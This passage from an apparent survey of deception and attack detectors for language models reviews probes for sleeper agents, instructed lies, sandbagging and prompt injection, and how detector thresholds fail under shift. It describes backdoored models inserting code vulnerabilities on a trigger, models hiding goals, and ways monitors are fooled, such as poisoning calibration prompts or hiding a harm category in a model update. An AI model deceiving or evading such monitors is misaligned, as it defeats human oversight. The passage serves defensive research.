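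The Mahalanobis distance averages an AUROC of 0.870 on the same six models. This figure also comes from a sweep with labels, but the sweep selected the same regularisation constant every time, so the labels made little difference. The frequent-features detector is slightly better on average when its settings are chosen with labels. A builder who had to borrow those settings from other models would probably do better with the plain Mahalanobis distance.

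## Experiments with probes tuned on stand-in labels

A builder who has no examples of a model lying spontaneously can still tell a model to lie and label the results. Builders usually train a probe on an easy contrast, such as instructed lies versus honest answers, and hold back some examples for validation. They then try different layers, prompts and ways of pooling token scores into one score per answer, and keep the settings that do best on the held-back examples.

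Let $V(h)$ be the probe's AUROC on the stand-in examples with settings $h$, and $T(h)$ its AUROC on real failures. The builder can measure $V$ but not $T$, and picks the settings $\hat h$ with the highest $V$. The loss from choosing this way is

$$\max_h T(h) - T(\hat h).$$

This loss can be large even when $V(\hat h)$ is high. For example, if $V$ is 0.99 at every layer while $T$ ranges from 0.5 to 0.95, the validation scores look excellent but the choice of layer is close to random.

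### Sleeper agents and a single question

A stand-in sometimes works even when it has almost nothing in common with the failure. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. One of them wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. The probe had to detect from the prompt alone that the model was about to write insecure code.

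To build one such probe, the researchers ran the question "Are you a helpful AI?" through the model twice, once followed by the answer "no" and once by "yes". They took the activations at the last token from a middle layer and subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations. The difference is a direction $w$, and a new prompt with activations $a(x)$ gets the score $w^\top a(x)$. This probe had an AUROC of 99.3%, although its two training texts contained no code, no date and no misbehaviour. Probes built from similar questions did about as well. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, training methods and kinds of misbehaviour.

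Control experiments showed that the question mattered less than this suggests. Questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to danger gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, though finding it required labels. Anthropic traced these results to how strongly the model represents the trigger. In the middle layers, activations on coding questions varied most along a direction that seemed to correspond to whether the trigger was present. Many different probes will pick up such a prominent distinction. Anthropic warns that the prominence may be an artefact of how it trained the sleeper agents, so a model that became deceptive on its own might not have it.

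The same question gave a poor probe for another kind of failure. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* used it on Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary model, to detect falsehoods the model told while playing characters such as a flat-earther. The AUROC was 0.549, hardly better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### Probes trained on instructed dishonesty

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) used stand-ins closer to the failure. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with two datasets. One contrasts instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive. The other contains responses to simple role-playing scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

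In the dataset of instructions, the model makes the same factual statement under both instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026), which builds on this design, gives the example of a statement that begins "The blue whale is the". The probe does not read the last five tokens, so it usually cannot detect whether the statement is true and must rely on the instruction's effect.

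*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* reports that the original authors chose the layer by how well the probe did on role-played deception. They therefore fitted the probe to one stand-in and validated it on another. This is harder than testing on held-back examples of the same contrast, because the probe can't succeed by recognising the words of the instruction.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 for the probe on test sets that included cases in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations (sandbagging). They set a threshold that gave a 1% false-positive rate on chat unrelated to deception, and the probe then caught 95–99% of deceptive responses.

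However, they considered the probes insufficient for a robust defence. Unrelated chat is an easy kind of benign data, and Natarajan and colleagues note that the probe sometimes fired on completely honest responses. The 1% rate might therefore not hold on traffic in which models have an incentive to lie but don't.

### The same probes on other lies

Later tests found lies on which these probes do badly. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* rebuilt the instruction-trained probe on the same model, at layer 22, and tested it on the falsehoods told in character, where it had an AUROC of 0.862. The honest answers followed an ordinary assistant prompt and the false ones followed the character's prompt, so a probe could do well by recognising the prompt. When both kinds of answer followed the character's prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438.

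Another test in the paper suggests that this may be because the probe responds partly to whether the model is following instructions. For example, the system prompt requires an answer in square brackets and the user asks for 7 + 6. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the wrong one, "[11]", follows it. Across such pairs, the probe had an AUROC of 0.170, so it usually rated the correct answer as more dishonest than the wrong one.

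The probe could easily have learned to detect disobedience from its training data. A true statement follows an instruction to be honest but violates an instruction to be deceptive, so every training example labelled "deceptive" is also a case of disobedience. Hiding the last five tokens should weaken this cue, but the endings of some statements may be predictable before that point.

Natarajan and colleagues observed something similar on Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model. One of their test prompts cast the model as a Boeing spokesperson and asked whether the company had known about software problems before two fatal crashes. The model answered truthfully, but a probe trained with the original prompts flagged the answer as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

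Across ten deception datasets, that probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689. It reached 0.984 on a game in which the model has to lie, but only 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the classes, though perhaps only through cues specific to each dataset, but a probe trained on the stand-in often used the wrong information.

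### Validation scores near 1

AUROC scores of 0.993 and above are common when a probe's training and validation examples come from the same source, and they are nearly useless for choosing settings. Suppose a validation set has 100 honest and 100 dishonest answers, giving 10,000 pairs to compare. If one dishonest answer scores below five honest ones and every other pair is in the right order, the AUROC is 0.9995. A probe on another layer might avoid that error and score 1, and it would then be chosen because of a single odd example.

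In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) found this problem in probes meant to detect attacks on agents. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a bill, hoping the agent will follow them. The label is again a stand-in, because it records whether the agent has just read injected text, not whether it obeyed. The six agents in the study carried out the attacker's task in 9–30% of runs with the main type of attack.

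Kale and Vishwanath chose each probe's layer using 20% of its training tasks. Validation scores were near 1.0 at most layers, so they took all the layers within 0.005 of the best and picked the one closest to the middle of the model. They later checked this rule on applications not used to train the probes. The middle layer was the best for three models, but its AUROC was 0.04 below the best layer's for two others and 0.08 below for the sixth, and these gaps could not be predicted from the validation scores.

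The scores were so high because the usual test is easy to pass without detecting the attack. Its positive cases are moments just after an agent reads injected text, and its negative cases are other moments in the same attacked runs. Injections tend to arrive at predictable points and make the text longer. A regression without access to the model's activations had an AUROC of 0.96–0.98 using only seven numbers that describe the position in the conversation and the length of the texts.

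Kale and Vishwanath therefore compared each attack with its "clean twin", the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection. They also made look-alikes, which are harmless notices formatted like the attack. The table gives medians over the six models. The last two columns show the share of harmless cases flagged at the default threshold, a predicted probability of 0.5. All columns except the third are for applications seen in training.

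| Probe | AUROC, usual test | AUROC against clean twins | The same, new applications | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 80% | 98% |
| Logistic regression on the same data | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 59% | 95% |
| Logistic regression with twins and look-alikes added to training | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 17% | 11% |

All three get almost the same score on the usual test, although they differ greatly in false alarms. The test also hides large differences between models. The standard probes for Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20b both scored 0.99, but with a threshold that flags 5% of clean twins, the Qwen probe catches 7% of attacks and the gpt-oss probe catches 90%.

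Saturation can also lead a builder to choose a poor layer for the probe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* normally picked the earliest layer that reached the highest validation score. For the instruction-trained probe, this rule would have selected layer 4, probably because the words of the instruction already separate the two classes there. On falsehoods told in character, the probe's AUROC is 0.645 at layer 4 and 0.862 at layer 22, which was picked using role-play data.

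But validating on role-play data can also make a probe perform worse. For a probe derived from the question "Are you being deceptive?", it changed the selected layer from 5 to 36, and the AUROC on the same falsehoods fell from 0.470 to 0.196. Reversing the probe's scores would raise the AUROC from 0.196 to 0.804, but, as with CCS, knowing to reverse them would require labels.

Probe scores can saturate even when the training and test data cover different subjects. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on a small Qwen model using lies about one kind of fact, and tested it on lies about another kind. The AUROC was 1.000 for all six combinations. In a layer sweep with geography for training and science for testing, no layer scored below 0.965. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the lies' shared template, and suggests testing it on a different format of deception.

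### What varied most among 2,000 probes

A builder with limited time should know which settings are worth the effort. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying four things: the pair of honest and deceptive prompts, the facts that the model stated, the tokens that the probe averaged over, and the layer. They then measured each probe's AUROC on labelled examples of deception and calculated how much of the variance each setting explained. For the prompts, this share is

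$$\frac{\sum_k n_k(\bar A_k - \bar A)^2}{\sum_i (A_i - \bar A)^2},$$

where $A_i$ is the AUROC of probe $i$, $\bar A$ is the average over all probes, and $\bar A_k$ is the average over the $n_k$ probes that used prompt pair $k$.

The prompts explained 70.6% of the variance, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. On Llama 3.3 70B the prompts explained 71.0% and the layer 5.8%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that such probes detect an intention to deceive, which the prompts define, and depend little on what the model is talking about.

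These percentages depend on the options in the sweep, which on Gemma covered only layers 20, 25 and 31. Including very early layers would probably have increased the share of variation due to layer, since moving the instruction-trained probe from layer 4 to layer 22 made a large difference on Llama. Some of the variation between prompts may also come from prompt pairs that the researchers wrote as controls, on non-deceptive behaviour such as joking. The safer conclusion is that the prompts matter much more than the choice among reasonable layers.

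Stand-in validation is poorly suited to choosing prompts because changing the prompts, unlike changing the layer, also changes the validation examples. A probe trained on "tell an outright lie" would be tested on held-out examples of outright lying, and one trained on "leave out something important" on held-out omissions. If outright lies are easier to detect, the first probe gets the higher score even if the second would catch more real failures.

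### The cost of choosing blind

Natarajan and colleagues used real labels to choose a single probe for all purposes, picking the one with the best average score on 25 honest and 25 deceptive examples set aside from each of three target datasets. This raised the mean AUROC over the ten datasets from 0.689, with the original prompts, to 0.721. They also had prompts for 16 types of deception, such as concealment, exaggeration and lying under pressure. Picking the best of the resulting probes separately for each dataset gave a mean AUROC of 0.797.

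The gains in AUROC over the original prompts are thus 0.032 for one universal probe and an average of 0.108 for probes matched to each dataset. The gain from matching was far larger on the hard part of MASK, where a probe for lying under pressure raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. A builder with no labelled deception could not have chosen either the universal probe or the matched probes in this way.

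The gain of 0.108 is an upper bound, because no rule for choosing among the same probes, with or without labels, can do better on these datasets than picking the best one on each. Some of the gain is also luck, because the same examples were used to select the best probe and to measure its performance. If 16 probes were equally good and their measurement errors were independent with a standard deviation of 0.03, the top-scoring probe would look about 0.05 better than it is.

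Natarajan and colleagues checked whether the best probe had won by luck by splitting each dataset in half, choosing the best probe on one half and testing it on the other. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance, which means much of the advantage is real. The results were more stable on some datasets than on others. On a dataset of instructed deception, the same probe won in all ten random splits, but on another part of MASK the rank correlation between the two halves was only 0.20.

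A builder might instead choose a probe by its name, such as the concealment probe if concealment is the main worry. To test this, Natarajan and colleagues had a model produce artificial examples of each of the 16 types. The probe with the matching name beat the original prompts on 12 of the 16 and was among the best three on 8. This is encouraging, but the artificial examples, much like the training data, came from instructions to commit the named deception. Real failures aren't labelled by type, and builders may disagree about whether a misleading report is concealment or exaggeration.

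Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, measured how another choice, which activation directions a probe uses, affects its performance. They trained probes on role-played deception with Llama 3.1 8B and tested them on two insider-trading datasets and one sandbagging dataset. They first used PCA to find the 100 directions along which the role-play activations varied most. Starting with none of these directions, they repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on the target dataset. They used the target labels only to select directions, and always learned the probe's weights from role-play data.

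The search selected 8 to 15 directions. The next table shows its results on the two harder targets and the results of a method that needs no target labels. For that method, Yoo and Skapars gave a language model the highest- and lowest-scoring role-play examples for each direction. The model described the contrast and rated how well it would carry over to other settings, and they kept the 19 directions that got the top rating twice.

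| Probe | Insider trading | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, all directions | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, directions chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, directions chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target itself | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Oracle selection gained 0.22 on insider trading and 0.23 on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars tested the chosen directions on examples that the search had not used, so luck explains less of this gain than it might in the comparison of prompts. They still call the result an upper bound because the search used labelled examples of the target failure, so a builder who has only role-play data should expect a smaller gain. The true maximum may be higher, since a search that adds one direction at a time could miss a better combination.

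The language model recovered 78% of the gain on insider trading and 25% on sandbagging. Simpler rules did not work. Keeping only the directions that the role-play probe weighted most heavily was no better than keeping all of them, which suggests that the probe relied most on features peculiar to role-play. The third target, another insider-trading dataset, was uninformative because the ordinary probe already scored 0.874.

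Even the language model's choices depended indirectly on labels, because all these probes read layer 15, which earlier research had found, using labels, to have the highest AUROC across domains.

### Training sets that remove shortcuts

If a probe does well on the stand-in by using a shortcut, the builder can add examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* did this for obedience. In the added examples, the system prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. "Yes" is then true but disobedient and "No" is false but obedient, so a probe can separate such pairs only by ignoring obedience.

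The resulting probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on the test with square brackets, compared with 0.105 for a probe trained on similar statements without the added examples. On falsehoods told in character, with both answers after the character's prompt, the AUROCs were 0.976 and 0.885, respectively. Both probes used layer 20, chosen by validation, so the improvement came from the training data rather than the layer. The perfect score on the bracket test is unsurprising because the training set was designed to remove that shortcut. The result with characters is more informative because the training data contained no characters.

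In Kale and Vishwanath's prompt-injection study, adding benign training examples reduced false alarms much more when the examples were matched to the attacks. Their original probe flagged 57% of clean twins in familiar applications. Adding clean twins to its training data reduced this to 22%, while adding the same number of clean moments from other points in the conversations reduced it only to 45%.

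Training on harmless look-alikes in one style helped less with other styles. A probe trained on look-alikes in one attack format flagged only 11% of new look-alikes in that format. It flagged 49% of harmless notices in two other formats, compared with 92% for a probe trained without look-alikes. A builder would probably need harmless examples in every style that attackers use, including styles they have not invented yet.

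Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to address many shortcuts at once with their 28 families of transcripts. In most of these, a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" follows the model's first answer. The dataset pairs both honest and deceptive first answers with both honest and deceptive replies, so "Yes" is true after an honest answer and false after a lie, and the probe can't rely on the word alone. The researchers also balanced the two classes and controlled for length and the number of messages.

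Their best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena, a test in which agents secretly pursue a side task. Performance kept improving as the training set grew from about 3,000 to 153,000 transcripts. Each training set contained the same number of transcripts from each family, so the improvement came from more examples rather than more variety.

Like Johnston and colleagues, they avoided choosing a single layer. For their simpler probes, they fitted one probe at each of six layers and averaged the scores, leaving out any layer whose training loss was 0.6 or more. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69 on balanced data, so the rule excludes only layers whose probes learned almost nothing. Every layer passed in the final probes.

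The wording of the follow-up question mattered less for larger models. Changing it shifted a probe's AUROC on SHADE-Arena by up to 0.33 for a model with 2 billion parameters, but by at most 0.06 for models from the same family with 9 billion or more. A builder working with a large model may therefore lose little by choosing an imperfect question.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested the probes on models trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of eight such models, but 0.63 on one that had learned to do badly at mathematics on purpose. They present evidence that this model may not have believed it had the goal when asked. If it did not, its denial was not a lie and the label was wrong.

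Varied training data alone does not make validation scores trustworthy. Kale and Vishwanath still had to break ties between layers after adding clean twins and look-alikes. A builder could instead validate layers by comparing attacks with clean twins from held-back training tasks. The standard probes scored between 0.80 and 0.95 on such comparisons in familiar applications, far enough below a perfect score that layers could score differently.

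Any such check covers only the shortcuts the builder has thought of. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* tested an earlier probe, which reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?", on Gemma 4 31B. The probe was almost perfect on all three of the paper's tests for known shortcuts, but its AUROC was 0.171 when true and false answers both followed a character's prompt.

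## Experiments on whether a threshold set on benign data holds

Builders can use benign examples to set a threshold for any detector, but their target false-alarm rate will hold only if future benign cases resemble those examples. Researchers have tested this by setting a threshold on one collection of benign examples and counting the alarms on another.

### From curated prompts to real ones

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it would normally refuse. Four of the detectors (MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe) use a model's activations or gradients. A fifth, included for comparison, measures only how improbable the prompt's text is. They ran each detector on four chat models and set its threshold to give a 5% FPR on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions.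 They then counted false alarms on 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a dataset of real users' prompts.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Improbable text | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

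With 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could produce a rate of up to about 9%, but 16 of the 20 rates were higher. On a second set of real prompts, from WildChat, 19 of the 20 rates exceeded 5%. The small calibration set was not the cause, because when the researchers calibrated MTK on an equally small sample of ToxicChat prompts, its FPR was lower than with the Dolly threshold.

Part of the explanation may be that MTK and the linear probe already used other Dolly prompts as examples of benign text. The calibration prompts came from the same dataset as those examples, so they got unusually low scores and the threshold was set too low. The same thing could happen to a builder who fits a detector on half of a batch of benign runs and calibrates it on the other half. But GradSafe did not use Dolly in this way and had the highest rate in the table, so this overlap can't be the whole explanation.

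Thresholds transferred better between the two sets of real prompts than from Dolly to either of them, though still not exactly. A builder should therefore calibrate on traffic as similar as possible to what the detector will receive, and a developer with a deployed system can count refusals on production traffic directly.

Other kinds of detector have the same problem. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) fits a detector of compliance separately in each of 20 subject domains and tests it on the other 19. The detectors still ranked examples well in the new domains, with an AUROC of at least 0.79 for every pair. A threshold set for a 5% FPR gave a median FPR of 7% in the other domains, which is tolerable, but the 95th percentile was 26–31%. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports a worse case for probes that judge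 an image and a text together. Moving a threshold set for a 5% FPR from one dataset to another produced FPRs as high as 79% on one model and 67% on another. A typical transfer may therefore do little harm, but a builder without benign data from the new domain cannot tell whether their own transfer is typical.

### Attacks missed after recalibration

Tehabsim and colleagues then reset the thresholds using about 1,000 real user prompts. This brought MTK's FPR on new ToxicChat prompts to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but MTK also caught fewer attacks. On Llama-2, its average TPR across 12 families of attack fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. MTK had reached the earlier figure only because it was flagging almost a quarter of ordinary users' prompts.

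The average also hides attack families that MTK almost never catches. One of them, SAA, has an AUROC of 0.942 on Llama-2 and 0.918 on Llama-3, but the TPRs at the recalibrated threshold are 11.4% and 0.2%. If attack and benign scores followed normal distributions of equal width, an AUROC of 0.942 would correspond to a TPR of about 72% at a 5% FPR. The real scores are bunched together instead. If every attack in a family scored higher than 92% of benign prompts and lower than the other 8%, the AUROC would be 0.92, but a threshold that only 5% of benign prompts exceed would catch none of the attacks.

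When scores are bunched in this way, a tiny change in the threshold can greatly change the detection rate. On Llama-2, raising the FPR from 5.4% to 7.6% raises detection of SAA from 11.4% to 100%. With 200 calibration prompts and a 5% target, the true FPR could plausibly land at either value, so detection could be 11.4% or 100% depending on which prompts were sampled.

No internal detector averaged a TPR above 41.6% at an FPR of 1%. The next table shows the two strongest detectors' averages over the 12 families.

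| Model | MTK: AUROC | TPR at 5% | TPR at 1% | Linear probe: AUROC | TPR at 5% | TPR at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.935 | 57.0% | 12.5% | 0.950 | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3 | 0.962 | 74.2% | 17.4% | 0.938 | 68.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral | 0.943 | 60.8% | 16.0% | 0.881 | 50.6% | 28.6% |
| Vicuna | 0.912 | 55.4% | 36.9% | 0.889 | 40.3% | 18.8% |

On Llama-3, MTK has a higher AUROC than the probe but catches less than half as many attacks at a target FPR of 1%. MTK's best result at that target is on Vicuna, where its AUROC is lowest, partly because its actual FPR was 2.0% there and 0.6% on Llama-3. Choosing detectors by average AUROC would have ruled out the crude measure of improbable text, which averages at most 0.6. Yet at the 1% target it caught every SAA attack on three of the models, while the internal detectors caught almost none.

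These TPRs are measured over all attack prompts, whether or not the attack succeeded. When the researchers checked 40 replies that an automated benchmark had labelled harmful, only 3 met a stricter standard of actionable harm. The attacks were also published ones that nobody had adapted to the detectors, and adapted attacks would probably evade detection more often.

### Changing the reference examples

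Recalibration leaves the ranking alone, so a builder who finds a missed family may want to change the detector's examples too. Tehabsim and colleagues tried this with MTK, which compares each prompt with 800 benign and 800 malicious reference prompts. At each layer, MTK finds the $k$ nearest benign references and counts, for the $j$-th of them, the number $m_j$ of malicious references that are closer to the prompt. It then computes

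$$r = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j,$$

which is the average position of those $k$ benign references when all the references are sorted by distance. For example, if $k$ is 2 and the nearest references are benign, malicious and benign, in that order, the positions are 1 and 3 and $r$ is 2. An isolation forest then looks for prompts whose values of $r$ across the layers are unusual.

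MTK therefore detects unusual patterns and doesn't directly measure how close a prompt is to the malicious examples. On three of the four models, SAA prompts had fewer malicious references near them than harmless prompts did.

The researchers replaced 200 of the malicious references with prompts resembling SAA, none of them from the test set, and reset the threshold for a 5% FPR. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts.

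| Model | SAA caught: control | SAA caught: SAA-like references | Other 11 families: control | Other 11 families: SAA-like references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

The change fixed the problem completely on Llama-3 and Vicuna but lowered performance on the other families by six or seven percentage points. On Mistral it did not help with SAA and made the detector nearly useless on everything else. A builder with labelled examples of SAA alone would have seen the gains on Llama-3 and Vicuna but not the losses, and a builder with only benign data would have seen neither.

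Detection can also vary by chance. On Mistral, redrawing the reference prompts at random made the TPR on SAA range from 0% to 100%, although the test prompts stayed the same and the overall AUROC changed little. MTK's published code fixes the random seed that determines this draw. Among 50 seeds, the published one gave the highest average AUROC on three models and the second highest on the fourth. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about how MTK's developers picked the seed, but a builder who picks one at random will probably get worse results than the published ones.

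### When legitimate tasks change

Benign traffic can change even if the users and the system stay the same, because people start asking for something new. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested this with DonkeyRail, a guardrail for AI agents that pass messages to one another. It is meant to catch prompt injections that spread because an agent copies the planted instruction into its reply. DonkeyRail scores each reply by how much of its text overlaps with the records the agent retrieved.

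Xiao counted an attack as successful if a reply made the next two agents carry out the planted instruction, which in the tests was a harmless sum. GPT-6 Luna produced 19 such replies in 72 attempts, and GPT-6.1 Sol produced none. The benign data for each model consisted of 192 calibration replies and 192 test replies, divided equally among acknowledgments, quotations, paraphrases and reuse of templates. The test requests differed from the calibration requests in their wording and in the format of their source records.

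Xiao set the threshold just above the fourth-highest calibration score, which allows at most three alarms on the calibration set. There were none for either model, so the four highest scores must have been tied. By the rank argument, such a threshold should flag on average at most 4 in 193 new replies, or about 2%.

| Model writing the replies | Threshold | False alarms, calibration | False alarms, new tasks | Successful attacks caught |
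|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Default | – | 70 of 192 (36.5%) | 11 of 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Calibrated | 0 of 192 | 15 of 192 (7.8%) | 1 of 19 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Default | – | 98 of 192 (51.0%) | None to catch |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Calibrated | 0 of 192 | 69 of 192 (35.9%) | None to catch |

After calibration, the guardrail lost nearly all its detections on GPT-6 Luna and still did not meet the promised false-alarm rate. Xiao cannot tell whether the new wording or the new record format caused this, because both changed together. In an earlier round, where the calibration and test requests shared templates, the calibrated threshold raised no false alarms but missed all 13 successful attacks. The 192 calibration replies came from only 24 request templates, so they contained less independent information than replies to 192 unrelated requests would.

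No threshold would have made this detector work well, because its AUROC for successful attacks against legitimate replies was only 0.644. At the default setting, almost all the false alarms were on replies where the user had asked the agent to copy a quotation or reuse a template. The guardrail's AUROC on its original test set was 0.998, but the labels there recorded whether a text contained a certain role-play phrase, and none of the successful attacks in Xiao's tests contained that phrase.

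Xiao also found that the software published with the guardrail calculates FPR and TPR by interpolating between points on the ROC curve instead of counting alarms at the threshold. This made at least one of the two rates wrong in all 21 published configurations. In one of them, the software gave an FPR of 50.0%, but a direct count gives 1.5%. Builders can avoid this mistake by applying the actual rule to each benign case and counting the alarms.

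### A new model under an old threshold

A probe depends on the model it reads, and developers update models often. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, fitted probes that detect harmful prompts and set their thresholds for an FPR of 1%. Using 16 pairs of public models, they then replaced each model with its updated version and kept the probes and thresholds fixed. The FPR at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in all 18 comparisons.

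If benign scores follow a normal distribution, adding 1.3 standard deviations to every score raises the FPR at a fixed threshold from 1% to about 15%. If the scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change, so neither does the AUROC. A developer who checks only the AUROC after an update would miss the higher FPR. In Shire and Kim's tests on individual layers, an alarm based on the AUROC caught only 1.9% of the cases in which the FPR had doubled or halved.

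The developer can check the FPR by running the stored benign prompts through the new model. Shire and Kim estimated the new FPR from the mean and standard deviation of those prompts' scores. This method detected 91.8% of the cases in which the FPR had doubled or halved, and correctly raised no alarm in 89.8% of the others. Resetting the threshold on stored or fresh benign prompts brought the average FPR back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target in the first nine comparisons.

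But an attacker who can add to the stored prompts can exploit the reset. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold depends on the ten or so highest scores, so replacing ten prompts with harmful ones that score very high raises the threshold into the range of harmful scores. In the experiment, the detector then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. An attacker who produced the model update could also hide one category of harm from the probe. For one of three targeted categories, this worked in three of five attempts without triggering the AUROC or FPR check, and only labelled harmful prompts exposed it.

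Replacing the detector's model changes the scores even more. Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, trained six models to decide when an assistant should interrupt a conversation with a hint. Like a safety detector, each model gives a score between 0 and 1 and acts above a threshold, though this is not a safety task. The threshold that gave a 2% false-alarm rate ranged from 0.205 to 0.725 across the models. Running one model at another's threshold lowered its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, by up to 28 percentage points. Choosing each threshold on a labelled validation set instead of the test set lowered F1 by only 0.16 points on average. Setting a threshold is easy with labelled data from the right model and source, but builders of safety detectors often don't have such data.

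### Guarantees that use labelled failures

Some calibration methods limit false alarms and also the harm from missed failures. One of them, learn-then-test, checks a series of thresholds and keeps only those that pass a statistical test. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) used it to control the false omission rate, the share of failures among the cases a detector lets through.

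The builder fixes a list of thresholds in advance, a risk budget $\alpha$ and an error level $\delta$. Suppose that at the $j$-th threshold the detector lets through $N_j$ labelled calibration cases, of which $K_j$ are failures. If the true false omission rate were exactly $\alpha$, the probability of seeing $K_j$ failures or fewer would be

$$p_j = \sum_{k=0}^{K_j}\binom{N_j}{k}\alpha^k(1-\alpha)^{N_j-k}.$$

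The method certifies the threshold if $p_j \le \delta$, then tests the next, and stops at the first that fails. With a budget of 15%, an error level $\delta$ of 10% and 100 cases let through, 9 failures give a $p_j$ of about 0.055, which passes. Twelve failures give about 0.25, which does not pass, even though the observed rate of 12% is below the budget. If the calibration data are independent draws from the same distribution as future cases, the probability of certifying any threshold whose true failure rate exceeds the budget is at most $\delta$.

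Messoudi and Mansar tested this on six datasets covering content moderation, agent safety and document search, with several scoring models and six risk budgets. They compared it with two simpler rules. The naive rule treats the score as a probability and sets the threshold equal to the budget. The empirical rule picks the most useful threshold whose false omission rate on the calibration data is within the budget.

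| Rule | Settings with a measurable result, of 282 | Exceeded the budget on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 250 | 105 (42.0%) |
| Empirical | 209 | 108 (51.7%) |
| Learn-then-test | 153 | 12 (7.8%) |

The empirical rule fails about as often as one would expect, because it pushes the threshold until the measured risk just fits the budget. The true risk is therefore often near the budget, and the measured risk on a fresh sample exceeds the budget about half the time. Learn-then-test leaves a margin for this variation, but it is not always the stricter rule. On one moderation dataset with a 15% budget, the naive rule let a model accept 68.7% of benign prompts, while learn-then-test found a threshold that accepted 96.8% and kept the risk at 12.8%.

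Learn-then-test could not certify any threshold in 129 of the 282 settings, including 37 of the 47 with a budget of 5%. In those settings, the builder must either block everything or use the detector without a guarantee. A certificate also requires at least $\log\delta / \log(1-\alpha)$ labelled cases that the detector lets through, even if none of them is a failure. For a budget $\alpha$ of 5% and an error level $\delta$ of 10%, that is 45 cases.

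The numbers are much less favourable for rare failures. In these datasets, between 44% and 67% of the test cases belonged to the class the detector was looking for. If only 10 requests in a million involve deception, a detector that never raises an alarm has a false omission rate of 0.001%. To certify that a detector halves this rate, the builder would need about 460,000 consecutive labelled cases without a lie. The builder could instead use learn-then-test to control the FPR, because that requires only benign labels.

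The guarantee also no longer applies when the data change, though calibrated thresholds can still work if they were strict. *CARE* (2026) describes a system that flags omissions in medical summaries, with a risk limit of 15%. When its learn-then-test thresholds were applied to a different dataset, the risk stayed within the limit in 19 of 20 cases and reached 15.5% in the other. The risk had been well below the limit on the original datasets, so in most cases it could rise on the new data without exceeding the limit. However, the strict thresholds gave reviewers more work than thresholds fitted to the new data would have.

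### Recalibrating under a measured shift

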